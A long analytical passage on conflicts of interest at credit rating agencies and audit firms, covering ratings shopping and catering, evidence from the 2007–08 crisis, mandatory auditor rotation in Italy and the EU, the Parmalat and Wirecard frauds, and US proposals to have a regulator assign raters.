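The inflation in ratings grows in proportion to how much the agencies disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this to explain why issuers could pay for ratings from the 1970s onward without causing obvious trouble for so long. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping for the best rating. As securities became more complex, the agencies' honest opinions differed more and shopping became worthwhile. The theory assumes that at least some investors don't correct for the inflation. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could mark the best rating down by 0.85 notches.

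Ratings shopping does less damage when the agencies make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation in the three-agency case falls by half, to 0.42 notches, because the issuer can exploit only the differences between their errors. Shopping also does less damage when investors insist on two ratings. If an issuer consults three agencies and drops the lowest rating, the highest is on average 0.85 notches too high, but the middle one is right on average, so an investor who relies on the lower of the two published ratings is not misled.

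Publishing every rating would stop ratings shopping. So would having someone other than the issuer choose a single agency, even if the issuer still paid the fee. Punishing the agencies would not stop it, because they have done nothing wrong.

### When reputation fails to prevent catering

In the 2012 published version of their paper, Bolton and colleagues model catering and shopping together. An agency examines an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency's analysis has a known probability of being correct. If the agency finds the investment bad and says so, the issuer declines to publish the rating and the agency loses the fee. If it reports "good" instead, it collects the fee but may lose future business if the investment defaults.

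Suppose, using invented figures, that the analysis is right 90 percent of the time and half of all bad investments default. A false report is then followed by a default with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The agency gains from lying if its fee is more than 45 percent of what it would lose if a default exposed the lie.

The model predicts that agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, because more investors take ratings at face value, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer, and because the agency risks less damage to its reputation. Adding a second agency gives the issuer another place to shop for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues find that, for the same rating policy, this can leave investors worse off than they would be with one agency.

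The mortgage market of 2004 to 2007 met these conditions unusually well. In the comparison used earlier for auditors, an auditor profits from staying silent when *d* × *V* is greater than *p* × *L*. A rating agency that refused a rating was nearly certain to lose the fee, so *d* was close to 1. *V* included more than the fee for one deal, because a few banks brought most of the business. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals (based on loans to borrowers with poor credit), 12 banks arranged 80 percent.

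The rating agencies' *L* also turned out to be smaller than Andersen's. Between January 2007 and January 2009, the shares of Moody's and of S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70 percent, but both agencies survived. Issuers still needed ratings and had few other places to get them.

### What the agencies' e-mails show

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published many e-mails in which bankers threatened to use other rating agencies. In 2006 a UBS banker told an S&P manager he had heard that a stricter model could leave S&P's ratings five notches below Moody's. He wrote that this would "kill" S&P's home-loan business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. In 2004 an S&P employee had reported losing a "huge" deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho because S&P demanded at least 10 percent more protection against losses than Moody's did. The employee wrote that losing the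 deal could affect future ones and that "we need to address this now".

Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group that rated CDOs of subprime mortgage securities, told a federal commission that he had managed to refuse only one deal in that job. The banker took that deal to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*).

Banks could also have individual analysts removed, as Enron did with Carl Bass at Andersen. Richard Michalek of Moody's testified that several banks had asked for a different analyst after he examined their deals closely, and his manager confirmed it. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the division, said she had moved analysts to protect them from abusive bankers but could not recall ever banning a banker.

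Threats to cut the fee are much rarer in this record. The subcommittee describes one occasion, in June 2007, when Merrill Lynch agreed to pay a higher fee for rating a CDO on the understanding that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's took the fee but replied that its analysis should be independent of any discussion of fees. In most of the other exchanges, the bank's leverage was that it could choose another agency.

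The CDO Vertical ABS 2007-1 is harder to classify. S&P's analysts complained that the UBS banker would not give them what they needed, and a senior director wrote that such deals were "likely not to perform". In the model, one tranche failed its test by a hundredth of a percentage point. After another day's work, an analyst found a mistake that had made the model too strict, and the tranche passed. S&P issued the ratings on 10 April 2007, giving the top three tranches AAA. By January 2010 all nine tranches were in default. The correction may have been genuine. But analysts who search for mistakes only when a deal fails a test will mostly find mistakes that help it pass, even if they never decide to bend a rule.

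Some staff saw no integrity problem. In a July 2007 e-mail, an S&P employee wrote that if the company suffered "an Arthur Andersen event", the cause would be arrogance, because the employee had never seen a more ethical organisation. The e-mail is an exhibit in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

Investigators choose which e-mails to publish, so the published ones are better evidence of how the pressure worked than of how often it changed a rating. The SEC had examined more than two million e-mails by 2008 and found only a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts.

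### Adjustments to 916 CDOs

The ratings themselves are better evidence of how often this happened. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA grades S&P gave to 916 CDOs with what its own computer model would have allowed.

Griffin and Tang explain the method in a 2009 draft. The agency simulates the losses on a pool thousands of times. It then finds a level of loss that the pool is unlikely enough to exceed under the limit for AAA, which at Fitch was a 0.08 percent chance over seven years. If that level is 30 percent of the pool, the other 70 percent can be rated AAA. Banks had free access to the software, so they usually knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

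On average the model allowed about 63 percent of a CDO to be AAA, but the actual share was about 75 percent. The agency had added 12.1 percentage points beyond its model, and 84 percent of its adjustments were upward. It added most where the model was least favourable:

| CDOs, by how much AAA the model allowed | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
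| Highest fifth | about 85% | about 0 | 85.3% |

An adjustment can be legitimate, since a good manager or an insurance policy may make a CDO safer than the model assumes. Griffin and Tang tested for such reasons and found that they did not explain the pattern. The agency later downgraded the CDOs with the largest adjustments more than the others, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect real strengths. These CDOs probably already had weaker assets, so the adjustments may not have caused their poor performance, but the agency evidently had no good reason to ignore the weakness.

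The draft also reports that before April 2007, only 1.4 percent of the AAA CDOs met the agency's published default risk limit for AAA. Most of the rest met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that the agency would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB if it had followed its model and its limits.

Griffin and Tang's 2011 paper *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two departments of S&P. The department that issued new ratings and dealt with the banks used more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored the same CDOs. Changes in the assets and gaps in time between the two reports did not explain the difference. CDOs with more generous initial assumptions were more likely to lose their ratings later.

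### Evidence for catering over shopping

In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7 percent, by value, of the AAA bonds that either agency had rated, and that the two almost always agreed on the grade. If ratings shopping had been the main cause of inflated ratings, most AAA bonds should have carried only one, favourable rating, with the less favourable one hidden.

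If shopping were the whole explanation, bonds with two AAA ratings should also have been safer than bonds with a single rating. But the bonds with two ratings did worse, although investors had paid more for them. The evidence from other markets is mixed. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that, among securities backed by consumer and other loans, those with only one rating had more downgrades, which is consistent with the shopping theory.

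Moody's and S&P agreed on CDO grades despite disagreeing about the risks. Griffin and colleagues compared the figures that both agencies fed into their models for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 percent on average and their estimates of correlation by 57 percent. When one agency's model was more lenient, the other agency moved towards it. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P added 7 percent beyond what its own model allowed. In the opposite case, Moody's added 3.5 percent.

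The adjustments predicted later downgrades, and the agency that had originally thought a CDO riskier later downgraded it further. This looks more like catering than like an agency reasonably treating a rival's opinion as information. Catering still depends on the issuer's freedom to shop, because an agency has no need to match a rival that the issuer cannot hire.

Fitch's growth into a serious competitor in rating ordinary corporate bonds provides another test. *Reputation and competition*, a working paper by Becker and Milbourn whose final version came out in 2011, used Fitch's market share to measure how competition affected Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative, matching the prediction of Bolton and colleagues. Becker and Milbourn found no support for shopping. The result is suggestive, because Fitch may have grown fastest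 where ratings were changing for other reasons, but it is evidence against the common proposal to fix inflated ratings with more competition.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

The corporate bond market of the 1970s comes closest to isolating the effect of who pays for a rating. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both Moody's and S&P had rated. Moody's charged issuers throughout, while S&P charged investors until July 1974 and issuers after that. Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond removes the effect of any change in the bonds.

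S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until the switch, after which the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to cut an issuer's interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point and save it about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only when the bond probably brought in higher fees or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests a conflict of interest.

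But the comparison shows only that S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, and S&P may have been too harsh before. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer gives an agency access to information that investors don't have. He found that issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits at the companies they rated. After agencies adopted issuer-pay, they also predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies.

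The two findings are compatible, because a rating can be both biased and informative. Suppose, with invented figures for the spread, that an investor-paid agency is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 rating categories. An issuer-paid agency knows more, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, but it rates everyone 0.2 categories too high. The mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy that adds the square of the bias to the square of the spread, is 0.36 for the first agency and 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 for the second, so the biased agency is more accurate. Investors could subtract the 0.2 if it were the same for every bond, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it is not, so a uniform correction would leave some issuers rated too low and others too high.

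### What issuer-paid agencies know

More recent evidence on inside information comes from accounting fraud. In 2025, Huang and Wang described a study they did with Pepa Kraft, which compared S&P with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay. The study covered 177 frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both agencies had rated. S&P's first negative action came on average 83 to 121 days before that of Egan-Jones. Adding S&P's actions to a statistical model for detecting fraud improved its accuracy by 2.5 percent, while adding those of Egan-Jones improved it by 1 percent. Both gains are small, and the original model was right only 54 percent of the time.

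Huang and Wang attribute S&P's lead to its access to companies' private information. Its analysts sign confidentiality agreements, see budgets and forecasts, and meet the company's executives. US rules generally ban companies from giving private information to selected outsiders, but make an exception for rating agencies. An agency could have this access without the issuer choosing or paying it. A regulator could order companies to give the information to an agency that someone else had selected, and Huang and Wang suggest requiring companies to share some private information with all agencies.

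Griffin and colleagues cite other studies in which investor-paid ratings did better. One found that issuer-paid ratings were less accurate and slower to change, and another found that Egan-Jones's ratings were superior. Which kind of rating is better seems to depend on what it is supposed to predict.

Investors can also be partial. A pension fund that already owns a bond, for example, would rather not see the bond's rating fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings depended on the position their paying client held in the company. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors who might notice it.

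The case for issuer-paid agencies is weaker for mortgage securities than for corporate bonds. Agencies could question the executives of a company they rated, but for a mortgage pool they mainly received data on thousands of loans from a bank that wanted to sell them. They had no duty to check whether the data were true.

### Bad data and bad models

Some of the loan data were false. One agency reviewed 45 loan files and found apparent fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one, according to an SEC report that Bolton and colleagues cite. The FBI had warned of growing mortgage fraud since 2004, and S&P employees were discussing it by e-mail in September 2006. Even an honest agency would have given ratings that were too high if it trusted the loan data.

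The models were also wrong about housing. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the firm's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things could get. The pattern of downgrades partly supports him. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that 64 percent of all downgrades of such pooled securities in 2007 and 2008 involved home equity loans or first mortgages.

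By July 2009, S&P or its rivals had downgraded 78.6 percent of the AAA tranches of CDOs in Griffin and Tang's sample that held mainly mortgage securities, compared with 30 percent for CDOs of company loans, though large-scale downgrades of the latter had begun only that April. Issuers paid for the ratings in both markets, so the difference must come largely from the assets, and probably from what the agencies assumed about house prices.

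The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the issuer-pays model, points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies could therefore still rank the bonds by risk. This was little help to investors who bought AAA securities expecting near-certain repayment, but it suggests that the agencies' analysis still had some value.

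Commercial pressure also slowed the correction of errors in the models, including one that S&P's own staff had found. In March 2005 a research director at S&P wrote that the agency could have released a better mortgage model months earlier if it had not had to "massage" the subprime figures "to preserve market share".

An agency assigned to these deals by a regulator would have had less reason to delay the new model or match Moody's. It might still have believed the false loan files and underestimated the risk of a national fall in house prices, because those mistakes did not depend on who chose the agency.

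## Mandatory rotation of audit firms

Unlike assignment, rotation leaves the choice of auditor with the company and only limits how long each firm can stay. Many countries have a milder rule, partner rotation, under which the firm can stay but the partner in charge of the audit must change.

### What a time limit changes

Supporters of firm rotation argue that a time limit caps the future profit an auditor can lose by reporting bad news (*V* in the test *d* × *V* > *p* × *L*). They also argue that a cover-up is more likely to come to light when a competitor will eventually go through the same accounts, which raises *p*.

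If *d* = 0.6 and *L* = $300m, as before, and the audit earns a profit of $5m a year, an auditor in the third year of a ten-year limit has seven more years of profit to lose, worth $35m. Reporting costs it $21m on average, while silence costs $15m if *p* is 0.05, so it does better to stay silent. In the fifth year the two costs are equal, and after that the auditor does better to report.

| Limit | Years in which silence pays, *p* = 0.05 | Years in which silence pays, *p* = 0.1 |
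|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 to 4 | None |
| 20 years | 1 to 14 | 1 to 9 |

If the prospect of a successor doubles the chance of exposure, an audit firm never gains by staying silent under the ten-year limit. Extending the limit to 20 years removes much of this deterrent.

Opponents reply that auditors know a company least when they are new to it, so errors are easier to miss in the first few years after each change. Each change also repeats the start-up costs that DeAngelo described. Opponents also object that the company still chooses the next auditor. If companies avoid strict auditors, as Cowle and Rowe's results suggest, regular bidding gives every firm that might compete for the work more reason to seem accommodating.

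Partner rotation limits the partner's interest in keeping the client, but not the firm's. The new partner inherits the old one's files, methods and most of the staff. To correct a past mistake, the new partner has to embarrass a colleague.

### The rules in Italy, Spain and the EU

Italy passed a rotation law in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. As Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta explain in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, a company appointed its audit firm for three years and could reappoint it twice, for a maximum of nine years. In 2006 Italy replaced the three-year terms with a single nine-year appointment. This took away the company's regular chance to drop its auditor, so it lowered *d* as well as limiting *V*. Italy also began requiring partners to change after six years, and later raised the limit to seven.

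Spain also required companies to rotate audit firms, but repealed the rule in the mid-1990s before any company had to change firms. A Spanish study found that auditors were no more willing to warn of a client's possible failure while they still expected the rule to apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has applied since June 2016 to "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The European Commission originally wanted a six-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company, but the final text sets ten years, after which the firm must stay away for four. Member states can allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, which the existing auditor may win, or 24 if it hires two firms to audit jointly. The lead partners must leave the audit after seven years. Accountancy Europe (2022), the profession's European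 trade body, counted 18 countries that allowed an extension after a tender, 15 of them by the full ten years.

The regulation bans many non-audit services. It caps fees for the rest at 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years, once an auditor has sold such services to a client for three years in a row. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor $25m for its audit and $27m for other services. Under the cap, a company that paid $25m a year for its audit could buy at most $17.5m of other services from its auditor.

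One of the regulation's stated aims is to reduce conflicts of interest from "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor", but it keeps that system. The company runs the selection, its audit committee recommends at least two candidates and says which it prefers, and the shareholders vote. The main exception is for some cooperatives and savings banks, which national law requires to use the audit association they belong to.

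### Why the United States rotates only partners

Firm rotation has come up repeatedly in the US since the 1970s. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014) traces the debate to 1977, when Senator Lee Metcalf published a study arguing that long relationships drew large audit firms too close to their clients' managers. The profession's own commission, for which Wiesen wrote a history of the securities acts, answered that firms could get the same benefit by changing the people on the audit. The profession added partner rotation to its rules in 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the requirement, making the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit step down after five years.

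The act also ordered the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to study firm rotation. The GAO reported in November 2003 that most of the large audit firms and companies it surveyed expected rotation to raise costs and make a failed audit more likely in a new auditor's early years. It concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence, and recommended waiting to see how the act's other reforms worked. The firms and companies surveyed were experienced, but they would also have borne the cost of rotation.

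The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011 with a concept release, a paper asking for public comment. The release included a remark that Andersen would have had a very different relationship with Enron in 1996 if it had known that its rival Peat Marwick was taking over in 1997. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to bar the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) reports that the PCAOB gave up the idea under political pressure early in 2014.

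### Audits before and after a handover

Much of the best evidence comes from Italy, because it required firm rotation for so long. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied 171 non-financial companies between 1985 and 2004, with 1,184 annual observations. They measured audit quality by abnormal working capital. Suppose a company had €20m tied up in stock and unpaid invoices, net of its own unpaid bills, on sales of €100m. If sales grow to €110m, one would expect €22m. If the accounts show €25m, the extra €3m may mean that managers are overvaluing stock or counting on invoices that customers will never pay.

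This measure was on average 1.2 percent of sales lower in an auditor's last three-year term than in its first, or €6m for a company with sales of €500m. The profit argument predicts this, since the auditor could no longer win reappointment. But an auditor also knows the company better in its eighth year than in its second, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. The simple averages hardly differed between the first and second terms, which fits a change in incentives somewhat better than steady learning. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, so if auditors were responding to the threat of replacement, companies seldom carried it out.

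Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, measured the effects of compulsory rotation in Italy. Outgoing auditors charged 7 percent more than normal in their final year, without reducing their effort or quality. Their successors charged 16 percent less than normal in their first year while working 17 percent more hours, so they charged about 28 percent less per hour. They more than recovered the discount through higher fees later, much as DeAngelo's account of low-balling would predict. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation.

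Horton and colleagues found no improvement in audit quality in the final year. They studied Italy from 2006 to 2012, when companies had to change both audit firms and partners. Their earnings-based measures of poor audit quality fell by 26 to 36 percent when the partner changed, but there was no additional fall when the firm changed.

By then, however, Italian auditors were moving to single nine-year appointments. An auditor with no reappointment to win in its third or sixth year has less reason to behave differently in its ninth, so if the profit argument is right, we would expect little change. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Horton and colleagues also found little sign that firm rotation helped under the older rule.

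They offer two readings of the partner result. A new partner may be enough, and changing the firm only adds cost. Or partners may take more care because they know that a rival firm will eventually see their work, in which case partner rotation might achieve less on its own. A study of American partners, who do not have to hand over to a rival firm, found no improvement after a change of partner, which slightly favours the second reading.

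Evidence on a partner's last year with a client also conflicts. In Winn's experiment, experienced American auditors who were about to hand a client to another partner planned to spend less time on it and more on their next client. A high risk of a PCAOB inspection offset the drop. Neither rotation nor inspection risk changed the size of the correction they proposed to the client's accounts. But a study of actual audits in China found more adjustments to the accounts in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. Chinese partners sign their reports by name, which may make them more careful about what a successor will find.

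Judging by the Italian evidence, audits were probably better in the last three years of a firm's tenure than in the first three, but nobody has shown a distinct improvement in the final year.

### Does a new firm look at different things?

Since 2017, auditors of public-interest entities in the EU have had to describe the most significant risks they examined, known as key audit matters. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) used these descriptions to check whether a new auditor examines different risks. The study covers 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022.

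| Year of the audit | Share of key audit matters that were new |
|---|---|
| No change of auditor | 19% |
| New partner, same firm | 22% |
| New firm | 37% |

The pattern remained after adjusting for company size, risk and other differences, and it held for both mandatory and voluntary changes. It appeared only in the year of the change. In 72 percent of the changes, the company moved from one of the four largest audit firms to another.

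Federsel's result need not contradict the finding by Horton and colleagues that the partner mattered and the firm did not, because they measured earnings and Federsel measured topics. A new firm may describe the same concern under another heading, or examine a new risk and find nothing wrong. Federsel's result still supports the claim that a successor brings a different view, which is a necessary step towards catching what the last auditor missed.

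### Choosing the successor

The regulation's formal selection process was supposed to reduce managers' influence. *The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024) examined how eight large Dutch companies chose their auditors and found managers involved at every step. The companies ran orderly tenders with scorecards, but used the scorecards more to make the process look formal than to decide. They saw almost no difference in quality between the bidders, so they relied on personal fit and on who seemed likely to be good to work with. These are sensible criteria for choosing a supplier, but they give bidders an incentive to appear agreeable to the people whose accounts they will check.

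Professional investors seem to see little value in rotation when managers choose the auditor. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) describes an experiment with 118 of them. Rotation made them more willing to recommend a company's shares than voluntary selection did, but only when the audit committee, rather than managers, had real power over the appointment. In two experiments described in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, amateur investors thought a new firm was no more independent than a new partner at the old firm, but they were impressed by a strong audit committee.

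South Korea goes further than rotation by having a regulator assign auditors to some companies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose their own environmental auditors and could keep each one for no more than three years, but false reports were still common.

### Parmalat and Wirecard

The Italian dairy group Parmalat shows how a company can get around rotation. In 1999 the nine-year limit forced it to replace Grant Thornton with Deloitte as its main auditor, but Grant Thornton went on auditing some of the subsidiaries. One of them, in the Cayman Islands, claimed to have almost €4bn in a Bank of America account that did not exist. The fraud lasted until December 2003. The EU limit has a similar gap, because it stops the old firm from auditing the public-interest entity but not its unlisted foreign subsidiaries.

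Wirecard, a German payments company, also invented cash. It filed for insolvency in June 2020, days after admitting that €1.9bn, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts run by trustees. EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade, up to those for 2018. According to the Financial Times, EY had relied for several years on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly.

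A ten-year limit would not have removed EY until about the time the fraud collapsed, and German law at the time allowed an extension to 20 years. The six-year limit the Commission first proposed would have brought in another firm around 2015. A firm that had not already been accepting the trustee's word might well have written to the bank, which is an ordinary audit step.

But EY had itself once been the new firm examining Wirecard's accounts. Wirecard hired it for a special review in 2008, after a shareholders' association attacked the accounts, and EY then replaced a small Munich firm as auditor. If Wirecard had been required to change auditors in 2015, it would again have chosen the new firm, and that firm could have accepted the same papers.

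The review that exposed Wirecard was a special investigation rather than a regular audit. In October 2019, after the Financial Times published evidence of fake business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the arrangements behind most of the profits from 2016 to 2018. EY pressed for confirmation of the cash, and two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly been moved, replied that the documents were false. Wirecard chose and paid KPMG, as it did EY. But unlike an ordinary successor, KPMG had specific accusations to test and a public awaiting the results, so a false clean finding would have been very risky.

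Germany responded in 2021 by abolishing the extension beyond ten years and making partners change after five. The EU has not changed its own limits. Albuquerque (2025), in *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*, said that the Commission had reviewed the rules after Wirecard and other scandals and saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes. She proposed to consult only on how national regulators supervise auditors, noting that some can search premises and seize documents while others cannot. The consultation took place in spring 2026, and Forvis Mazars, in *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* (2026), said an initiative might follow later in the year. More consistent supervision could raise the chance of catching a bad audit, but companies would still choose their auditors.

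## Auditors and raters assigned by a regulator: the United States and South Korea

The US and South Korean legislatures have voted to take the choice of auditor or rating agency away from the party being examined. In 2010 the US Congress told the SEC to set up a system for assigning rating agencies to mortgage bonds and similar securities, but it has never done so. South Korea's law took effect in November 2018, and its regulator now assigns auditors to more than a thousand companies.

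### The Franken-Wicker amendment

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis. Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, sponsored the amendment, which covered structured products, meaning mortgage securities, CDOs and other bonds that depend on a pool of loans.

The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, issued in May 2011, reproduces the full text. For its first rating, an issuer would have to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board instead of approaching an agency directly. The board would pick one of the agencies it considered qualified for that type of security. It could use a lottery or a rota, and could give more work to agencies whose past ratings had proved accurate, but it could not ask which agency the issuer preferred. An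 agency could refuse a deal, but would have to explain why in writing.

The amendment would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency, but they would still have paid it. Agencies could have set their own "reasonable" fees unless the board decided to regulate fees. In the test used for auditors, *d* would have fallen almost to zero, because an agency that gave a low rating would have been as likely as any other to rate the issuer's next deal.

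Issuers could also buy more ratings, as long as they told the public which one came from the assigned agency. An issuer with an assigned A could therefore shop for a AAA and publish both. Investors would at least see the A, which shopping would not have inflated. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, argues that the board would also have had to make issuers use the assigned rating.

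The House and the Senate dropped the amendment in their negotiations. Dyess reports that the rating industry protested and that Representative Barney Frank removed it because he saw too many open questions about its consequences. As a compromise, Congress passed section 939F of the act, which ordered the SEC to study the assignment of raters and report within two years.

Section 939F says that after the report, the SEC "shall, by rule" create a system in which the issuer cannot choose the agency that gives the first rating. The SEC must use the Senate's design unless it finds a better one. But it is to do this as it finds "necessary or appropriate in the public interest", which gives a reluctant regulator a good deal of discretion. The SEC has not written the rule, although PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78o–9* shows that the section is still in the US Code.

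### The SEC's objections

The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff examined three options: assigning agencies, improving an existing rule on sharing data with rival agencies, and changing how agencies earn money. The staff recommended holding a roundtable.

One objection in the study was that assignment would give agencies less reason to compete on quality, since an agency that is sure of its share of the work gains little by improving its analysis. This is a fair criticism of a plain lottery, though before 2008 the agencies had competed largely by being lenient. To address this problem, the amendment would have sent more deals to the agencies with the best records. This would work only if the board could tell which agencies were best.

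It is hard to tell which agency rates bonds more accurately, because few highly rated bonds default in a normal year. Suppose two agencies each give 200 bonds the same grade, but the better agency's bonds each have a 2 percent chance of default and the worse agency's have a 4 percent chance. On average, 4 of the better agency's bonds will default and 8 of the worse agency's. But if the defaults are independent, the worse agency will have no more defaults than the better one about 15 percent of the time. Mortgage bonds tend to default together, so the board might need to wait for a housing slump to learn which agency's ratings were better.

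The board might also have struggled to find enough capable agencies. In 2011 eight agencies had registered with the SEC to rate structured products, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings. An equal lottery among the eight would have cut those three agencies' combined share of new deals to 37.5 percent and given the rest to firms with much less experience. Dyess suggests a fund for training the less experienced firms.

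Another objection was that investors might treat an assigned rating as officially approved. The amendment required a disclaimer that no federal agency had evaluated or certified the rating, but it is doubtful how much a disclaimer helps when a public body has picked the rater. The rest of Dodd-Frank was meant to reduce investors' reliance on ratings, partly by removing references to them from federal rules.

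The study also covered who would judge the raters. Under the amendment, the board would evaluate each agency and its methods every year. Congress has otherwise barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, as Kane, then head of the SEC's ratings office, explained in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* (2020). The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) included a warning that politicians might start "inquiries" into ratings they disliked once the government directed the process. Nobody had tried the plan, which the Financial Services Roundtable, a lobby for large financial companies, called "costly, imperfect, and untested".

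At the SEC's roundtable in May 2013, Martin Hughes, the chief executive of the mortgage company Redwood Trust, proposed that no agency should rate two deals in a row from the same issuer, according to Dyess. Dyess points out that under this form of rotation an agency would still have the same reason to please the issuer, because it could be hired for the deal after next. An advisory committee to the SEC considered assignment again in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it, according to *Nationally Recognized Credit Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Securitization* (2021), a paper from the Structured Finance Association (SFA), which represents the industry that assignment would have affected.

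### Rule 17g-5

The main reform aimed directly at the issuer-pays conflict in structured products was Rule 17g-5, which the SEC had already adopted in 2009. The rule is meant to make an inflated rating easier to expose by giving other agencies the data they need to rate the same deal.

The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains that the agency an issuer hires must keep a password-protected list of the structured products it is rating. Each entry gives the address of a separate website, where the bank arranging the deal must simultaneously post everything it gives the hired agency. Any other registered agency can access this website for free after certifying to the SEC how it will use the data, and can then publish an unsolicited rating.

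The rule should raise *p*, the chance that a false rating comes to light, but the issuer still chooses which agency to hire and pays its fee.

Very few agencies have used the rule. One group commenting on the 2019 amendments said its members had hardly ever received a request for access. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020) reports that in ten years the SEC could not identify a single unsolicited rating published under the rule. Intralinks sells the data rooms that banks use to comply, so it had no obvious interest in calling the rule useless.

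The reason is probably money. Intralinks notes that analysts rating a deal backed by commercial property may have to visit buildings that account for up to 65 percent of the loans by value. Only the hired agency earns a fee for this work, and the others can't easily charge investors because of the free-rider problem. There is also a condition meant to stop agencies from browsing. According to DFIN (2023), another provider of these websites, agencies that use the data regularly must rate at least 10 percent of the securities they look up. This may have put off agencies that only wanted to check a rival's work occasionally.

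Some large agencies have published commentaries criticising particular ratings. A commentary costs much less than a full rating and might still embarrass a lenient competitor. In 2020 Kane asked the industry whether agencies should be able to use the rule's data for commentaries, and whether the rule was working.

### S&P after it lost business

Dodd-Frank also created the SEC office that Kane ran, which examines every registered rating agency each year. Kane said compliance had improved noticeably since 2013, though examiners still found faults in how the agencies managed conflicts of interest. The International Institute of Law and Finance's *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023) says the post-crisis changes have had "little or no impact" on the central problems. The petition draws heavily on one long-standing critic, the law professor Frank Partnoy. The market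 for commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on offices, shops and hotels, provides more direct evidence.

In July 2011 S&P withdrew its ratings from a $1.5bn deal arranged by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, days before it was due to close, because it had found an inconsistency in its own method. The banks had to pull the deal, and issuers largely stopped hiring S&P for the main type of commercial mortgage security. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings* (2020), Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker compared S&P's grades with other agencies' grades for the same bonds, since most of these deals carry ratings from several agencies. After losing the business, S&P became more lenient relative to its rivals, then won some of it back.

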